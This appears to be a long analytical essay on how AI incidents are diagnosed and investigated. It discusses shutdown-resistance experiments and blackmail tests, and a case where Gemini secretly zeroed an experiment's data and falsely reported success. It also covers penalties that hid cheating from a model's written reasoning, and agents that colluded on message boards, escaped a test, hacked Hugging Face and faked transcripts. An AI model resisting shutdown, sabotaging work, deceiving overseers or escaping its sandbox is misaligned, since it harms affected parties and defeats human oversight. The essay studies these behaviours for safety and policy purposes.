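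Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in a similar environment. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

| What the model learned | Obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
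| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Requesting the next problem triggered the shutdown, and any other action counted as disobedience, even looking at a file first. Google DeepMind could read Gemini's chain of thought, whereas Palisade could not read o3's. Whenever Gemini disobeyed an advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. The prompts that made Gemini comply also made o3 and o4-mini comply every time, in 500 runs each.

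The fourth condition is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a model that cared about its own survival should have resisted most when facing replacement. The increase from 84 to 100 percent is harder to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. They stated which instruction took priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems because they had noticed that it sometimes tried to obey by doing nothing.

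Palisade's further tests of thirteen models, summarised in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), showed more persistent resistance. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs without an instruction to comply. With that instruction, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's figure only to 67 percent, but it fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own, which it took as more evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal.

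Google DeepMind concluded that the environment showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence of misalignment. A commenter objected that the result also fit a more worrying explanation, that a model might work out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, and resist unless a clear order outweighed that reason. The same reasoning would apply to almost any task, and nobody can write a clear order for every situation. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task was enough to explain the data, and that a general drive for self-preservation was possible but unsupported.

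They disagreed less about the experiment than about what to call a tendency that a clear instruction can override. The rerun is strong evidence against a survival drive that makes models disobey clear instructions in this setting. It can't rule out a weaker drive or show how models would behave when their instructions don't anticipate the conflict. Thorstad adds that the evidence for resistance comes largely from one task, in which the models could do no serious harm, and from one model, Grok 4.

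People who read Palisade's first result as a will to survive had therefore reached an alarming diagnosis too early. Anthropic's first diagnosis in July 2026 was also premature, but reassuring. Investigators who always suspect the model, or always excuse it, will be wrong in one of these cases.

### What written reasoning can hide

The chain of thought helped settle the shutdown dispute, but developers can easily make it less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. Among the cases where the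 model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention doing so rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent refers to the number of cheats, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. Counting suspicious words would therefore have shown an improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its cheating less often.

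A model's reasoning can also be uninformative without any such pressure. When models misreported their work in the task-gaming experiments, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, and little more than a statement that they would now summarise what they had done. An investigator can't tell from this whether the model intended to mislead or had a habit of writing cheerful summaries.

Asking a model for its reasons has similar problems. In Palisade's tests, one model said it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite. *Why did my model do that* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 sometimes disclosed a company's wrongdoing to an outsider. The model gave many reasons at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, but removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour more than any other edit.

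A model's written reasoning is still the best source of ideas about what to test. Researchers at Google DeepMind might not have thought of the conflict between tasks without reading the complaints about unfinished problems in Gemini's reasoning, but they confirmed it by changing the instructions.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company. As Thorstad recounts, the model could learn from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a report that year on *agentic misalignment*, its term for agents that harm their own operators to pursue a goal, Anthropic found the same behaviour in models from several companies. In a version of the test where Opus 4 could send messages itself,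 it used blackmail in 96 percent of runs.

The first explanation was based on what the models wrote. They mentioned the threat of replacement, or a conflict between their goal and the company's, and then reasoned their way to blackmail. Anthropic also checked whether the models were just playing along with a test. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence that Opus 4 was not just playing along, but the researchers did not control what it believed, so the two groups of runs may have differed in some other way.

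Later experiments weakened the self-preservation explanation. The Alignment Forum essay reports that Hopman and colleagues removed a line from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail. So the prompt line, rather than the model's stated motive, explains most of the behaviour, but it can't explain the 18 percent of runs in which the model still resorted to blackmail without it.

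In 2026, *Teaching Claude why* considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the model had picked it up from its original training text and the later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic came to favour the second explanation, partly because its safety training at the time had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without agents using tools. This is compatible with the finding about the prompt, since the training could have left the tendency in place and the line in the prompt could have brought it out.

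In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic researchers Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) try to tell confusion from intent by looking at what a model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote and how small changes affected it. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at a fictional AI laboratory. After it objected to an experiment, the project lead told it that the decision was final. In 11 of 20 runs, the model secretly interfered, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros.

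In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail and that it should "intervene subtly". It then reported that the experiment had succeeded, and admitted what it had changed only when the project lead asked detailed questions. Confusion is a poor explanation, because Gemini planned the concealment before it acted and could have refused. It is harder to rule out that Gemini believed this was only a test. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made a difference.

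### Three faults at once

Changing one condition at a time works best when there is one cause. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to save money. At first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. In a postmortem that September, it blamed three overlapping infrastructure bugs and denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

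The first bug, from 5 August, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different version of the service. It initially affected 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software that picks each next word miss the most likely one. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the first bug much more common, and at its peak it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers did not immediately connect the surge in complaints with that change.

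The three bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and machines at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. If engineers had fixed one bug and checked for improvement, the other two could have hidden the effect, and the engineers might have wrongly concluded that the bug they fixed was not a cause. Anthropic's standard quality tests also missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

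OpenAI had a related difficulty that April, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that several training changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspected that together they had caused the flattery. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this. Investigators who suspect several causes have to test combinations, and each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations. Six possible causes, each present or absent, give 64 versions to run.

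### How many reruns are enough

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun may not repeat the act even when nothing has changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of an autonomous agent that called this randomness a fundamental limit on reconstructing incidents. If an act occurs with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance that $n$ reruns all miss it is

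$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model commits an act in one of every 200 runs on average, an investigator who reruns it 100 times has a $0.995^{100}$, or about 61 percent, chance of never seeing the act. The investigator needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.995$, or about 600, reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the act occurs | Chance that 20 reruns miss it | Chance that 100 reruns miss it | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it |
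|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | Under 0.1% | 29 |
| 2 in 77 (the DeepSeek shortcut) | 59% | 7% | 114 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 61% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

An investigator who reruns an incident 100 times without reproducing it would often be mistaken to conclude that it was a freak event or that the log was wrong, as the table shows. An act that occurs once in 200 runs would occur about 5,000 times in a million uses. Anthropic's first infrastructure bug affected 0.8 percent of requests, so 100 test requests sent through the same system would have missed it about 45 percent of the time.

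Sample size also limits claims that a remedy works. Google DeepMind saw no disobedience in 1,000 runs with the clearer instructions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and its researchers acknowledged that more runs might reveal some. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rule it out. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to 14 percent.

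Measuring a partial improvement takes far more runs. An investigator needs about 9,400 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, that a change has halved a 1-in-200 rate. If each run takes an agent hours, that may be unaffordable.

Restarting the model shortly before the act takes less compute than rerunning the whole task. If the model repeats the act in 20 percent of reruns from a late point in the transcript, 14 reruns give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The Alignment Forum essay suggests restarting from different points to find the step after which the act becomes likely. But reruns from a late point already contain the decisions that led there, so they can show only why the model didn't stop. An investigator who wants to know why it started toward the act still needs to rerun the whole task.

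## Who may investigate an AI incident, with what access and by when

Rerunning an incident requires the model, its transcripts and a copy of the environment it worked in. Usually only the developer has all three, so outsiders have to ask for access. In July 2026, the victim of an intrusion by AI agents did not know whom to ask, and the company that had built the agents did not know it was involved.

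### How two companies found they had the same incident

On 16 July Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. Staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Safety filters blocked their requests to the commercial models they tried first, because the filters could not tell an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

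Hugging Face's first diagnosis was right about how the attack worked. The company did not know which model was responsible, but said it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model. Both possibilities suggested a human attacker, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not mention that a developer's own models might have escaped from a test. That is understandable, since OpenAI later called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

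OpenAI had received warnings for weeks, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a security test whose agents are using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
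| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's internal systems starts a new investigation |
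| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI timeline dated the customer enquiry to 16 July. Whichever date is correct, the enquiry asked the victim of OpenAI's own agents whether OpenAI should worry about an attacker.

The two companies needed each other's records to make the attribution. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so each company had independent evidence to check its records against. When OpenAI went public the next day, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint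 to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

OpenAI's responders treated the problem on 5 July as a weakness in one server. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. But the agents were cooperating to get round the tests, so they were likely to look for another weakness. Staff had noted the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance. This resembles FirstEnergy's control room, where several people each held a piece of the evidence. OpenAI's case is at least a borderline case of lock-in under the rule that evidence reaches an institution when it reaches its staff. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could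 have triggered an earlier response.

### What METR asked for in July

In May METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 28 July METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

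METR wanted investigators to find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they had deceived people or colluded. It also wanted them to determine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

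### Three people at OpenAI for six days

OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry the next day. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

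OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, when virtually all the transcripts were produced. Either way, the inquiry left out the message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off the alert that led to the discovery.

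The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled those in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore look for a cause in the test but not in the training. The test did matter, because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, but that does not explain why a model responds by attacking another company.

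Wijk and colleagues also could not query or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Sealing off a model that had just broken into another company was prudent, but it meant that nobody could do what Anthropic did with Mythos 5, restarting the model with one detail changed to see whether it stopped. Wijk and colleagues could establish what the agents did and wrote, but had much less evidence about what would have changed their behaviour.

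Even so, the inquiry found a different motive from the one OpenAI had reported in July, which was that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated grader would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

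The findings depended on getting more data. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that read about the plan but took no part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, when it was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had held them to the two days first planned, the published report would probably have included that mistake.

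### Too much to read

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each had been only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and about 32 working years for all of them.

The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They said these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and checked samples by hand where they could. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the first, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

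Anthropic's monitor had the same weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analyst had intentionally played down the deception. A model from another developer would have made the check more independent, though Hugging Face's experience suggests that model's filters might have blocked the material. The METR team also ran into such filters until OpenAI switched them off.

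### Was the inquiry independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

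Critics objected that the dates and questions were too narrow, and some said an inquiry could not be independent if the company under investigation could edit the report and decide whom to invite next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern had affected how they drafted and redacted theirs, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

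The critics are right that OpenAI's control limited what readers could learn, especially about training. But OpenAI did not suppress embarrassing findings, such as the discovery that agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and it gave the investigators more data each time they found a gap. Platformer notes that nothing had required the company to publish so much. Without this inquiry, readers would probably have had only OpenAI's account.

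### The missing report on the Claude incidents

Preparing for its agreement with METR over the Claude intrusions led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident. A company that knows an outsider will look at its files has a reason to search them more carefully.

If the initial eight weeks began around the time of Anthropic's September assessment, they ended in early November, but there is still no sign of a report. On 5 December METR's home page featured the Hugging Face investigation and an assessment of research at Anthropic, but nothing on the Claude incidents. METR's *Updates* listed no report on them in late November either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted METR's August and November investigations. The agreement may have been extended, or the two sides may still be discussing redactions.

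### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what terms a report on the incidents might have. It estimates how much faster the company is now improving its models. It is not an incident investigation, but it had far more time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

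METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Only part of the evidence for the estimate is public. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. To accept the estimate of "about twice", readers therefore have to trust that the evidence they cannot see supports it and that METR interpreted that evidence well. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible readings. METR had the right to reveal where its findings depended on redacted material, and it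 published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

Outside access can still correct a company's public account. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the confidential version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as commercially necessary but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

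The terms of METR's three inquiries differed a good deal:

| | Hugging Face intrusion (August) | Anthropic's risk report (October) | Research at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | One internal report | Internal data, about fifteen interviews |
| Could it run the model in question? | No, the main model was locked | No | It did not ask to |
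| What the company could do to the text | Redact non-public information | Redact anything or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Some reasoning and figures | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is the only one without redactions, but it relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so there was less to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much an investigation reveals. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced new arrangements for outside evaluators.

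### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

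In July one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

That complaint covers two delays, the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have helped if Anthropic noticed early and waited, but not if it noticed late, in which case it needed better monitoring. Such a deadline would never begin for a company that never examines its transcripts.

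The police needed to know only that the tip was false, but they needed to know immediately, whereas a regulator would want to know why the model submitted it, which may take weeks to establish. A rule could therefore set a deadline of a day or two for warning the people affected and a longer one for explaining the cause. The harm here was slight only because someone or something had marked the tip as spam.

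### What the laws require

Reporting laws differ most on when the deadline starts and what happens after the first report:

| Law | First report due | Deadline runs from | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Learning that the model was involved | Under the code, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
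| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest disruption | Becoming aware of the incident | The first report may be incomplete, but a complete one must follow |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovering the incident | The developer may amend its report |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | No clear duty to amend |

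Europe's code comes closest to requiring developers to revise a diagnosis, because they must keep reporting while the incident is open. California's SB 53 allows corrections but does not require them. If it had covered the Claude intrusions, Anthropic could have filed its July diagnosis of operational failure without having to revise it later. None of these laws has an equivalent of the aviation rule that investigators must reopen a closed case when significant new evidence appears.

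SB 53 would probably not have covered the intrusions. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and it excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. A false tip that ended up as spam falls far below its threshold. California also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a correction might reach the state but not anyone who had relied on the original.

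Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require developers to report certain events, such as a model hiding its actions from monitors, but only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The intrusion began in a structured test, so on a literal reading the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it. A court might decide that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment. A clearer rule would exempt only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

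### When the clock should start

In the OpenAI incident, the deadline depends heavily on when the clock starts. A 15-day deadline counted from the alert of 27 June would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. Counted from 5 July, when responders found that agents controlled the server, it would have been 20 July. Counted from when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, it would have been 4 August. A 72-hour deadline counted from 5 July would have been 8 July, the day the agents found their second way out.

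An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. A regulator receiving it on 8 July could hardly have acted in three days, and would have known only of trouble inside OpenAI's network. But writing a report would have made somebody at OpenAI consider the June and July alerts together, and might have kept the tests from resuming until someone had explained the message board.

The reporting deadline could reasonably run from when staff trace unauthorised activity to a model, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. Counting from the first alert would be unworkable because security systems produce far too many, and waiting until a company is certain of what happened would reward slow investigation. The first report could then be a paragraph stating what happened, which model was involved and who might be affected, with the cause left blank. Developers would rightly object that such reports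 would often concern nothing serious, but a short form with no explanation would at least take little work to complete.

### Preserving evidence before explaining it

Evidence of an AI incident can disappear quickly, and the AI under investigation may be able to alter it. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in over 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The ones they spotted came from small experiments. Most transcripts also had gaps, partly because agents' working environments had been reset. By the time OpenAI collected the main record of the message board on 20 July, other agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have altered the record significantly, but could not rule it out.

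In an October article on AI cover-ups, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Continuously copying transcripts to a system the agents cannot reach would be a simple first step. Under a related rule in the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes.

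Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories within hours. Nobody should have asked them to wait for an investigator. They could copy a system before changing it if that took only minutes, and otherwise keep a list of their changes. The locked model is a harder case because an encrypted copy preserves the evidence, but investigators can't use it until somebody builds an environment secure enough to run it.

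A company can preserve evidence first and still speak publicly before the investigation is over. If OpenAI had said nothing until 26 August, Hugging Face and the police might have spent five more weeks looking for a human attacker. OpenAI was right to announce whose models were responsible the day after it found out, but it could have left the motive open.

### Would an independent board work better?

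A board created by law, such as the one for cyber and AI incidents that members of Congress proposed in November, could demand transcripts instead of negotiating for them. It would choose its own dates and questions and decide which details to withhold. In the Hugging Face case, it could have examined the events of May and 19 July and asked how the model had been trained. The Horizon scandal showed how much it matters whether the organisation under suspicion controls access to the records.

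Developers object mainly that investigations could expose secrets. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors, and transcripts of successful attacks could help criminals. Aviation investigators handle trade secrets routinely, but a board that held files from every leading AI company would be an unusually attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A board with a legal right to return to a developer's premises could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive material there, as METR did at OpenAI.

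A board might also get less cooperation than invited researchers. The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues were forthcoming, but people who expect a lawsuit or a fine may be more guarded. Separating investigation from blame, as aviation does, would probably help here too. Government investigators would not always be neutral either, since one of the summer's incidents occurred in a test that the UK AI Security Institute was running.

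Staffing looks manageable if the board takes few cases. METR documented 44 incidents in May. Investigating them all with as much on-site work as the August inquiry, 18 working days each, would take one person about three and a half years. Doing as much work on each as the November assessment took would require one person for about 26 years, or 26 people for about a year. Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them, because they would have to understand both advanced models and computer intrusions, and the companies under investigation hire the same people. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so money is not the only constraint even for a charity.

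The volume of minor cases is a stronger objection. Anthropic's search alone flagged millions of transcripts, and no board could examine a meaningful share of such material itself. METR proposes having developers log incidents and reserving full investigations for the worst. But the developer would then decide which incidents look serious, which is itself a first diagnosis. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff judged on 27 June that the test could continue. A board should therefore also investigate a few randomly chosen cases that developers rated as minor, to learn how often the rating is wrong.
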